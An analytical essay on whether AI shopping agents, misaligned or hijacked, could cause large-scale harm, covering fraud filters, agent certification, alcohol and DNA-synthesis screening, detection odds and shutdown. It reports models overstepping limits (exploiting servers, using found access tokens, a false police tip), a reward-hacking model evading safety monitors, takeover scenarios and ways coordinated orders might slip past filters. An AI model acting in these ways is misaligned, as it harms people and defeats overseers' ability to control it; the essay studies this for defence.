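Shops care whether an account is real because they usually bear the loss when a thief buys something online with a stolen card number. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* that Ben Leventhal, who runs a rewards company for restaurants, expects merchants to bear this risk for agents' orders too, at least for now.

Fraud scoring is the usual defence. A program checks each order for signs seen in earlier fraud, such as a billing address that doesn't match the bank's records, and estimates the order's risk. The shop accepts orders that look safe, rejects the riskiest and may have a person review some of the rest. The card's bank can also ask the cardholder to confirm the payment.

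Shopping agents make some of the old evidence less useful, because an automated visitor may now be working for an honest customer. Norman Menz, who runs the security company Flare, told the same panel as Leventhal that criminals will run their own agents with stolen identities and cards, and will also hijack other people's agents.

Fraud scoring should still catch many stolen cards. A hijacked agent is harder to spot because the account, card and delivery address are all genuine. The same would be true of a misaligned agent shopping from its user's own account, perhaps one with years of ordinary grocery orders, so a check for impostors would correctly find none. A sudden change in spending might still raise the fraud score, but Fowler's eggs were charged to his own card and sent to his own address, so the order contained very little that a fraud filter could detect.

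### Certified agents

Mastercard, Visa and American Express now certify shopping agents. *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, Mastercard's guide for merchants, lists the networks' criteria. An agent must confirm who the customer is and get explicit permission before buying. It must also pay with tokens, accurately record what the customer asked for, including quantities, and follow privacy rules. If an agent passes, the network adds it to a registry of trusted agents.

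The shop then has to recognise the agent. A certified agent signs its requests to the shop's website, much as a user's device signs a mandate. The shop, or the company that handles its web traffic, checks the signature against a key registered with the network. Mastercard recommends rejecting any signature valid for more than eight minutes, and any request that repeats a one-time number, so that a thief can't copy an old request and send it again.

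ChatGPT's agent signs its requests, and OpenAI publishes the key for verifying them, so a shop can confirm that a visitor comes from ChatGPT. The signature doesn't show whether a card network has tested and certified the agent.

Certification is optional, and some people run their own open-source agents without any network's credentials. Mastercard advises merchants not to block an agent for this reason alone, and to apply the same card checks as for any online order. But *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases* (Retail TouchPoints, 2025) reports that in July 2025, Shopify's rules for the shops it powers barred agents from paying without a final human review. Some retailers have tried to keep outside agents away altogether.

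Certification is probably worthwhile for preventing ordinary mistakes and covering their losses. An agent that records quantities accurately is less likely to deliver 72 eggs, and American Express covers its cardholders' losses from errors by registered agents, which gives customers a reason to choose one. But none of the networks' requirements, as Mastercard describes them, involves checking agents for hidden aims. That would be a lot to expect of a card company, since the models' developers can't reliably do it either.

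Mastercard bars agents from paying with a card that a customer has saved at a shop, even when they are logged in to the customer's account, because the bank couldn't then tell that an agent had placed the order. Under such a rule, Operator could not have bought Fowler's eggs. But Mastercard relies on agents to observe this limit and says that merchants need take no action. This is reasonable when the companies involved are honest, but it is a poor defence against an agent that ignores its instructions.

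### Buying a bottle of wine

In *How to prepare for and safeguard AI-driven online alcohol sales*, Brannon (August 2026) wrote that OpenAI prohibits alcohol in ChatGPT commerce and that Google's direct checkout excludes anything that requires an identity check. The companies' own pages support both statements. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated on 29 September 2026, prohibit drinks with more than 0.5% alcohol. Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account* says that items that need identity verification, such as alcohol and tobacco, are ineligible for checkout.

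OpenAI and Google both leave much of the work to merchants. Under OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service*, merchants must ensure that their product listings comply with OpenAI's list of prohibited products. OpenAI can also remove a listing for any reason. Google requires merchants to mark each product that is eligible for checkout and treats unmarked products as ineligible. This default is sensible because a merchant that forgets to fill in the field loses a sale but breaks no rule, though it doesn't help if a merchant marks a restricted product such as wine as eligible by mistake.

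These rules have a narrow scope. OpenAI's list covers product listings and merchants in its "shopping experiences", and Google's covers the checkout on Google. Neither page mentions an agent that opens a wine merchant's ordinary website in a browser, which is how Operator shopped and how Muse still often does. ChatGPT's access to products outside those listings has also grown. When Visa connected its network to ChatGPT in June, Fortune reported that agents could buy from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa.

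The prohibited-products list, as written, doesn't stop OpenAI's agents from buying wine on such a site, though OpenAI may well have other rules that do, or may train the agents to refuse. It is fair to summarize the policy as "ChatGPT doesn't sell alcohol", but the claim that its agent can't buy alcohol would need other evidence.

The wine merchant has to apply its own checks on its own website. Many sites begin with a box in which visitors confirm that they are over 18 or 21. Brannon points out that this only records a claim, so age still has to be verified at checkout, pickup or delivery. The box is even less meaningful when an agent clicks it, because the agent has no age and may not know the user's. An agent that orders through a direct connection may never encounter the box. Brannon therefore recommends running the age check on the shop's server as part of the order process, and sending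 customers from unsupported AI services to the shop's own checkout.

The law still applies to the seller whatever software placed the order, but its requirements vary by place. According to Brannon, Texas requires some shops to inspect and electronically scan the buyer's ID, although the state won't discipline businesses over this until September 2027. Louisiana requires an age check and a signature at delivery, and the seller or carrier must keep records for two or three years. In the United Kingdom, online sellers must take steps to prevent sales to minors, including checking the recipient's age at the door. Brannon helps run an e-commerce agency and was writing an opinion piece for the drinks trade, so these examples are a better guide to the kinds of rules that exist than to their exact terms.

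The ID check at the door is probably the hardest part of this order for an agent acting alone, because software can't answer a door or show ID. An adult who hadn't asked for the wine would also learn of the order while the courier was still there, and could send it back.

The courier checks only the recipient's age, so an adult can accept the bottle without showing who decided to buy it or why.

A signed mandate can't replace this check. It may show that the user wanted one bottle of red wine for under $20, but it doesn't prove that the user is old enough to buy it. Brannon argues that alcohol sellers now need to keep proof of the customer's age and proof that the agent followed the customer's instructions, and to link both to the order. Mastercard and Google have developed a format, Verifiable Intent, that links a customer's verified identity to the instructions given to an agent and the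 resulting purchase. It could make record-keeping easier, but the shop would still have to verify the customer's age.

Trade buyers face a stricter process. In the United States, a business that buys alcohol to resell at wholesale needs a federal permit, and state permits determine what it can buy and where the goods can go. Brannon advises sellers to check the type of licence and its expiry date, then limit the account to authorised buyers and approved delivery addresses. An agent could place orders from such an account, but only after the seller had identified the business, so the seller would know much more about its customer than a supermarket knows about someone who buys flour.

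### What the filters can catch

Many of the platforms' rules on restricted goods concern minors, fraud and illegal trade, and several others seem meant to avoid awkward refunds. OpenAI bars weapons, prescription medicines and forged documents. It also bars cruise tickets and timeshares, which it groups with travel services that have a high risk of chargebacks. Its ban on live animals would have kept Claudius's betta fish out of ChatGPT's listings. Google's checkout excludes engraved gifts and goods that the buyer can't return.

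A filter can still be useful against a danger its designers never considered. If a harmful plan depends on one particular dangerous article, refusing to sell that article is an excellent safeguard, because nobody has to guess whether the buyer is a teenager, a criminal or a misaligned agent, or what the buyer intends. This supports the scale version of the objection, which holds that software can't obtain the right kind of help for a catastrophe, since sellers generally already control the things most obviously suited to causing one.

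The filters apply to items one at a time. The rules on wine are the same whether the buyer plans to serve it at dinner or ruin a neighbour's carpet with it. Flour normally has no item check, so an order needs only a real account and a working card. The fact that a lawful order passes every filter is therefore almost no evidence that its purpose is harmless, and this was already true when all the customers were human.

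Sellers could try to judge the purpose of each order directly, but false alarms would far outnumber dangerous orders. At DoorDash's volume, a program that wrongly flagged one harmless order in a thousand would produce some 770,000 false alarms every three months, or more than 8,000 a day, and the flagged orders might include one or two dangerous ones, or none. Staff reviewing the list would soon stop expecting to find anything. Asking customers what the flour is for wouldn't help much, since the shop has no practical way to confirm the answer.

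Shops also have little reason to try. A shop can lose its licence for selling wine to a child, and it can lose the money if it accepts a stolen card. But it risks almost nothing by selling flour to an account with a valid payment, whatever happens to the flour afterwards.

### Suppliers that screen their customers

Makers of synthetic DNA check more than the payment. A researcher sends them a genetic sequence, and they build the DNA and post it back. Biologists rely on this service for ordinary research, but some sequences come from dangerous pathogens or toxins. Many suppliers therefore screen the sequence for signs of danger and the customer for anything suspicious. Stewart writes in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that most suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary body whose members commit to both checks.

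A DNA supplier can judge an order better than a grocer can, because a DNA sequence carries information about what it might do, while a bag of flour gives no sign of how it will be used. The supplier also knows more about its customers and can consider whether an order makes sense for the laboratory that placed it. An agent with a payment card would still have to be buying for somebody the supplier was willing to serve. These checks are slower and more expensive than a grocery checkout, and Stewart notes that the screening produces many false alarms that people then have to review. A specialist supplier can absorb the delay and expense more easily than a supermarket could.

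In the United States, screening began with the industry. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the years after 2002, when scientists made a virus from synthetic DNA. By the middle of that decade, private groups had written screening software that suppliers could choose to use. Later, a federal framework from April 2024, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that followed it. An executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

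The replacement policy arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, sets out its requirements. Anyone receiving federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the laboratory machines that make them, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also have orders screened by a service that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified.

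CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the earlier system depended largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. The main improvement is that NIST will now test the screening. The government will also publish a list of approved suppliers. Institutions have good reason to use it, because one researcher's violation can count against a whole university, and an institution can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

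The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and because it is a condition of funding, it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Many suppliers screen these customers anyway, but as of December 2026 no general federal requirement obliges them to. A future administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on the agency's budget.

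Bills in both houses of Congress address the screening of synthetic DNA orders. NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one law that would apply to every supplier, reseller and maker of DNA-printing machines selling in or from the United States. Many of the companies that would have to comply support mandatory screening. Leaders of American firms that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter in June asking for it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA makers that screen voluntarily have a reason to support a mandate, because screening costs money and they have to compete with firms that don't do it.

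The European Union is at an earlier stage. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products, as White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains. The proposal, available from the Council of the EU, describes national screening rules as "divergent or absent". Health ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

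Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares the American screening effort with those of Britain and New Zealand. Hopkins argues that US rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. That is plausible for a law covering the whole American market, but the November policy gives foreign suppliers a weaker reason to comply, since they need approval only for sales to customers with federal funding.

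## Whether a misaligned agent could use these channels at scale

A grocery order is a long way from a catastrophe. To argue from one to the other, someone worried about misaligned agents needs five premises:

1. The agent has an aim that would do catastrophic harm if it succeeded.
2. It has money of its own, or authority over somebody else's.
3. The goods or services it can buy would serve that aim.
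4. Somebody receives what it buys and uses it as the aim requires.
5. Nobody recognises the pattern and stops it in time.
6. So the agent causes a catastrophe.

All five premises have to be true of the same agent, or group of agents, at the same time. Guessing a probability for each and multiplying them would probably give too low a figure, because an agent clever enough to hide a pattern of purchases from a bank would also be better than most at finding people to use what it bought.

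The orders so far support a modest version of premise 2. Agents spend their users' money, nearly always after the user approves, though Operator once did so without approval. But the sums are small, and nobody has given a shopping agent anything close to the trillion dollars that Lee was willing to grant for the sake of argument.

AI shopping agents are much weaker evidence for premise 3. They have bought eggs, bubble tea and a games console, none of which would help cause a catastrophe. Most consumer goods are safe for a household to own, and filters on restricted goods block many of the exceptions. Buying more of these goods wouldn't help much either, since a large quantity of flour, for example, is mainly difficult to store.

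Grocery orders are also poor evidence about the most important purchases in Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs rent servers, acquire property and later build factories. Karnofsky notes on Cold Takes that a customer generally doesn't have to turn up in person to rent server time from Amazon. Computing might be the most useful purchase for an AI that wanted to run more copies of itself, and it requires no physical delivery.

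Couriers have delivered agents' orders many times, which supports one half of premise 4. The other half, that somebody will use the goods for a purpose only the agent has in mind, has no recorded example. In the recorded cases, the people who received the goods either wanted them or were puzzled by them. No known order tests premise 5, because none was part of a harmful pattern that anyone could have noticed.

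### The harmful aim

Shopping orders are no evidence for the first premise either. The best evidence comes from what developers have published about their own models.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models doing things they should not have done on real websites. Some exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Others accessed data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on their page-fetching tool. One submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House.

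The police tip form is the case closest to shopping. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms in general. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the police tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

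Anthropic had forbidden purchases, but the model did something else that Anthropic had not thought to rule out. Robb was similarly surprised that letting his agent answer messages also let it give out his address. The people who write these instructions have to anticipate mistakes, and a model that tries thousands of pages will make the ones they missed.

A researcher at Anthropic was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project. A state agency charged a fee for its data, but the model found an access token in the agency's online dashboard and used it to search the database for free. A spending limit would not have prevented this, because the model spent nothing.

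These are clear cases of AI agents acting against restrictions on the real internet, but they are not evidence of a plan, because the actions served tasks that somebody had assigned. Anthropic calls most of them "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't finish a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Evidence of a plan would be separate actions, preferably in separate sessions, that served the same unassigned end, or preparation that made no sense for the assigned task.

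The police tip would have been a very bad plan, because the message asked the police to get in touch but the model left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, but says its view of these cases may change.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls the models' actions misaligned. But each incident involved a single copy of Claude working on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence.

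An agent that treats restrictions as obstacles to get around can do damage even when its goal is harmless. To cause a catastrophe this way, though, it would need a task that it could finish only by doing something catastrophic, and buying the weekly groceries isn't such a task.

Experiments also provide some evidence that training can give a model an aim of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 tasks in which cheating earned a reward. The model became strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Anthropic ran several of its public models through the same simulations, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

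No user gave the model the aim of getting a high score, and that aim carried over from one task to another. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog also presents case studies in which models pursued motives of their own against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk from its models' own actions to be low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). That estimate predates Claude Mythos 5, so it may be out of date. Premise 1 is less speculative than it was a few years ago, but there is still no sign that it is true of any agent people shop with.

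### One agent with one user's account

Suppose a single misaligned agent had access to one household's account. The card has a limit, the groceries go to the user's home and the user sees the bank statement. A malicious adult with the same card could do more than the agent, because they could collect, store and use the goods. Smith's point about malicious people with money is strongest in this case. If such adults rarely manage to cause disasters by shopping, an agent with access to the same account is unlikely to cause one.

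Most of the damage is to the user's bank balance, so a refund would undo much of it, but it would not reverse a delivery or work already done. If an agent sent a painter to the wrong house, for example, a refund would not remove the paint from the owner's fence.

A company's account is more worrying. The company may already have a trade account, a warehouse and staff whose job is to unpack whatever arrives and send it to the right department. The staff have no reason to doubt that their employer wanted it. If an agent ordered supplies for such a company, premise 4 would be largely satisfied before it bought anything. However, companies usually have someone who compares invoices with budgets, which few households do.

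### Many copies of one model

Ten thousand copies of a model start from the same trained parameters, so they all share any fault in those parameters. Human customers are less likely to share a fault because they had different upbringings.

Copies of a model can act alike without communicating. If an unusual circumstance leads one copy to buy things nobody asked for, any other copy that meets the same circumstance might do so too. A change to a popular shop's website might expose thousands of copies to such a circumstance in one morning. Karnofsky assumes that AIs would deliberately work together, and suggests in a footnote that they could do so by opening email accounts and writing to one another. Acting alike by accident requires much less than that, and is more likely today.

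Copies of a model still don't all do the same thing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a security challenge that the UK government's AI Security Institute set for Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking, so this rate shouldn't be applied to shopping agents. But the result suggests that a fault shared by all copies of a model can show up in only a fraction of cases, and that it is hard to predict which ones.

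Suppose a company's shopping agent has access to 10 million accounts, and a fault leads it to place an unwanted $50 order on 0.1% of them. The agent would place 10,000 orders, costing $500,000 in total.

Once the agent has spent half a million dollars on these orders, the shops have the money and the goods are at 10,000 addresses, with people who didn't ask for them. For the orders to serve a common purpose, these people would have to use the goods in a coordinated way, or someone would have to collect the goods. The agent could send everything to one address instead, but 10,000 parcels arriving there would be easy to notice.

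Using more accounts would give the agent more money to spend, but more people would notice. If all 10 million accounts placed the order, the total would be $500 million, and 10 million households would notice the same unexpected parcel.

Copies of the agent could empty shelves and tie up couriers without any help from the people who received the goods, by placing a very large number of orders at once, much as Alibaba's giveaway overwhelmed its app. This would take far more than the 10,000 orders in the example, which would add only about 0.1% to the over eight million orders DoorDash customers place each day. Even a successful rush would cause disruption rather than catastrophe, because shops can cancel orders and restock.

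### How soon somebody would notice

Nobody at DoorDash would notice the extra orders from volume alone, because they would make up only 0.1% of the total. To detect them, a person or program would have to find something wrong with the orders themselves.

Suppose, in a second invented example, that each unwanted order has a 1% chance of being flagged, and that the chances are independent. The first flag then comes on average at the 100th order, because 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. Half the time it comes by the 69th. The probability that 500 orders all pass is

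0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.0066,

or about 0.7%. With 10,000 orders, one would expect about 100 flags, and the chance of none is practically zero. Even a weak filter therefore seems very likely to catch a large scheme.

That calculation is too optimistic, partly because it counts orders and leaves out time. The damage after the first flag depends on how fast orders come in and how long people take to stop them. An agent that bought one thing a day would take more than three months to reach its 100th order, and if a person then needed a day to respond, only one more order would get through. But if 10,000 copies all ordered within the same minute, every order would be placed before anyone had read the first flag.

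Physical work takes time, which gives defenders some extra time to respond. A shop can cancel an order tonight if the parcel was due to ship tomorrow, but it can't do the same for groceries that arrive in fifteen minutes.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Shops buy their fraud filters from a small number of companies, and copies of one model may place very similar orders, so a filter that passes the first order is likely to pass the rest. In the extreme case, the filter has a 99% chance of passing all 500 orders and a 1% chance of flagging all of them. Each order still has a 1% chance of being flagged, but the probability that all 500 pass is now 99% instead of 0.7%.

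Similarity can also help defenders, if somebody compares the orders. It would be very strange for 10,000 accounts to order the same carton of eggs on the same afternoon, even though a single order would not be suspicious. Companies that screen orders for many shops are best placed to notice this. OpenAI is working with four of them, Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd, as Constantin noted in the article on ChatGPT Wallet. The stated purpose is to stop their systems from rejecting legitimate agents' purchases. The same data could reveal many agents making the same mistake, if the companies decided to look for it.

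A flag also has no effect until somebody acts on it, and staff who are used to false alarms may dismiss a real one. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some training tasks as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

The summer's incidents suggest that detection can be slow. Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. One of the break-ins during security tests happened in January 2026 but wasn't discovered until August, because Anthropic had missed a set of transcripts in its first search of about 141,000. Both incidents took months to discover even though Anthropic was running the model or had its transcripts.

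A spam filter stopped the AI's false tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The filter worked even though nobody at the police department knew that an AI had written the message. Ordinary institutions have many defences like this against cranks and fraudsters, and some will work on agents without modification.

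Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could also search far more records than a detective could. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as serious as the four it already knew about. A developer that suspected 10,000 copies of its model would have a record of nearly everything they did, often including their reasoning, whereas an investigator who suspected 10,000 human customers would have only their receipts. These records probably give defenders their biggest advantage against an AI compared with a human gang, but they help only after the AI has acted.

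### Switching the model off

If a single company runs all the copies of a model, it can stop them all at once, whereas police have to arrest a human gang one member at a time. A card network could also stop much of the spending by refusing to issue more payment tokens to that company's agents.

Anthropic has used milder versions of this power. After the July incidents, it built a program that monitors models during its internal security tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the program blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reported that it also built software that blocked all of those cases in a trial. However, it is easier to block cases that have already been studied.

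Anthropic took these steps in its own tests, where the main drawback was delay. An agent that millions of people were paying for would be harder to switch off. A company would surely do it in a visible disaster, but if it saw only an odd pattern in the grocery orders, it would more likely investigate and leave the agent running. No company can switch off a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers, though such copies also lack a common owner who could push a faulty update to all of them.

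Karnofsky isn't much reassured by the ability to shut AIs off. Cold Takes describes a scenario in which AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow, and wait for a chance to act together. A few get caught stealing or lying, but people keep using AI because it is so useful. Meanwhile, some AIs acquire servers beyond their developers' reach, with the help of human allies or by deceiving the company that runs them. Karnofsky expects warning signs, but compares them to the signs before a revolution, when people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly.

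The events of summer 2026 fit the part of the story about scattered incidents uncomfortably well. Companies disclosed break-ins by their models, and people kept using the models to buy groceries. But this would also have happened if the models were merely careless, so it is weak evidence for the rest of the story. The waiting AIs would also have to keep a common purpose through years of retraining and replacement (Operator lasted six months as a separate product) while developers read their transcripts.

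Shopping plays little part in Karnofsky's story, because the AI no longer needs a shopping app once it has its own servers and loyal human helpers.

### An agent with funds of its own

When an agent spends a user's money, the user can see the payments on a bank statement. Nobody would receive such a statement if the agent had its own money, which cryptocurrency makes technically possible. Banks open accounts for people and companies, whereas a cryptocurrency wallet is controlled by whoever holds its secret key, including a program. The network accepts any payment with a valid signature, whether a person or a program made it.

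*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs that let AI agents pay one another through blockchains, which are shared ledgers that work without a central bank. In one common design, called x402, an agent asks an online service for something, such as a dataset. The service replies with a price and a payment address. The agent pays, then repeats its request with proof of payment, and the service delivers. The process has no checkout page and doesn't require a person to be present.

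Alternatives to card payments are attractive mostly because a task might involve hundreds of tiny payments for data or computing, and card networks have to authorise each one separately. Nobody designed these alternatives to help an AI escape from its owner.

The money in an agent's wallet usually comes from a person or company, who can write rules into the wallet, such as a cap on total spending or on the number of payments in a day. The wallet checks each payment against these rules before any money leaves, so the cap applies no matter whom the agent pays. Under AP2, the limit depends on the shop and wallet provider having adopted the system. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues identify "misuse under valid authorization" as a remaining problem. As with mandates, a payment can satisfy every rule and still serve the wrong purpose.

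Cryptocurrency would remove some of the protections in the earlier cases. There is normally no bank to reverse a payment, so an owner who discovers a mistake depends on the seller to return the money. Cryptocurrency does leave better records, because payments on a public blockchain are hard to delete and anyone can look them up. But the record only identifies a wallet, so an investigator still has to find out who or what controls it.

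The most important case for the argument is an agent that has no owner or has hidden money from its owner. Such an agent would first have to earn, steal or receive the money, and Karnofsky suggests trading and research as ways to get it. The survey covers designs and their weaknesses, so it is good evidence that agents can hold and spend money in this way, but it doesn't show that any agent has built up a fortune.

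An agent with its own cryptocurrency would still need an address and a courier to get groceries, and many shops take only cards. Cryptocurrency is most useful for buying things online from other software, including data and computing. An agent's own funds therefore strengthen premise 2 considerably but leave premise 4 almost as weak as before, except when the agent buys computing for itself, which nobody has to receive. Identity checks on large customers at server rental companies would probably do more to prevent such purchases than any check at a supermarket.

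### When an outsider takes control

A hijacked agent looks much like a misaligned one to a shop, but the harmful aim is that of an outsider who has planted instructions on a page the agent reads or taken over the agent's account.

Hijacking makes two of the premises much easier to satisfy. Some people clearly have harmful aims, so premise 1 doesn't depend on a theory of how training goes wrong. A criminal can also physically collect and use the goods. One piece of planted text on a popular page might hijack thousands of copies of an agent, since they share the same weaknesses. For the next few years, large losses through shopping agents seem more likely to come from hijacking than from misalignment. But most criminals want money, and those who steal this way have little reason to cause a catastrophe.

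A model with bad aims also needs a different remedy from one that a stranger has tricked. Improving a model's aims won't protect it from being tricked, and catching the stranger won't correct a model's own bad aims. Fraud detection is one of the few defences that could work against both problems.

*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) tested a detection system on artificial payment data with simulated shopping agents. The system caught every order that exceeded an agent's permissions and 99.7% of cases where one agent impersonated another. It caught only 72% of compromised agents, meaning legitimate agents that an attacker had manipulated or taken over.

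A compromised agent is harder to detect than an order that exceeds a limit. A simple rule can catch the order, but the agent keeps its real identity and permissions, so the system has to detect it from its behaviour. Adding the customer's spending history helped most, raising the system's F1 score from 52% to 67%. F1 combines how much fraud a system catches with how often its alarms are right. Also adding information about the agent raised the score only to 69%.

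Both the customers and the attacks were simulated, so the figures could be quite different for real purchases. A misaligned agent might well be harder to catch than a hijacked one. A hijacking usually causes a sudden change in what the account buys, but an agent that had done a household's shopping for a year would itself have made most of the past purchases that new ones are compared with.
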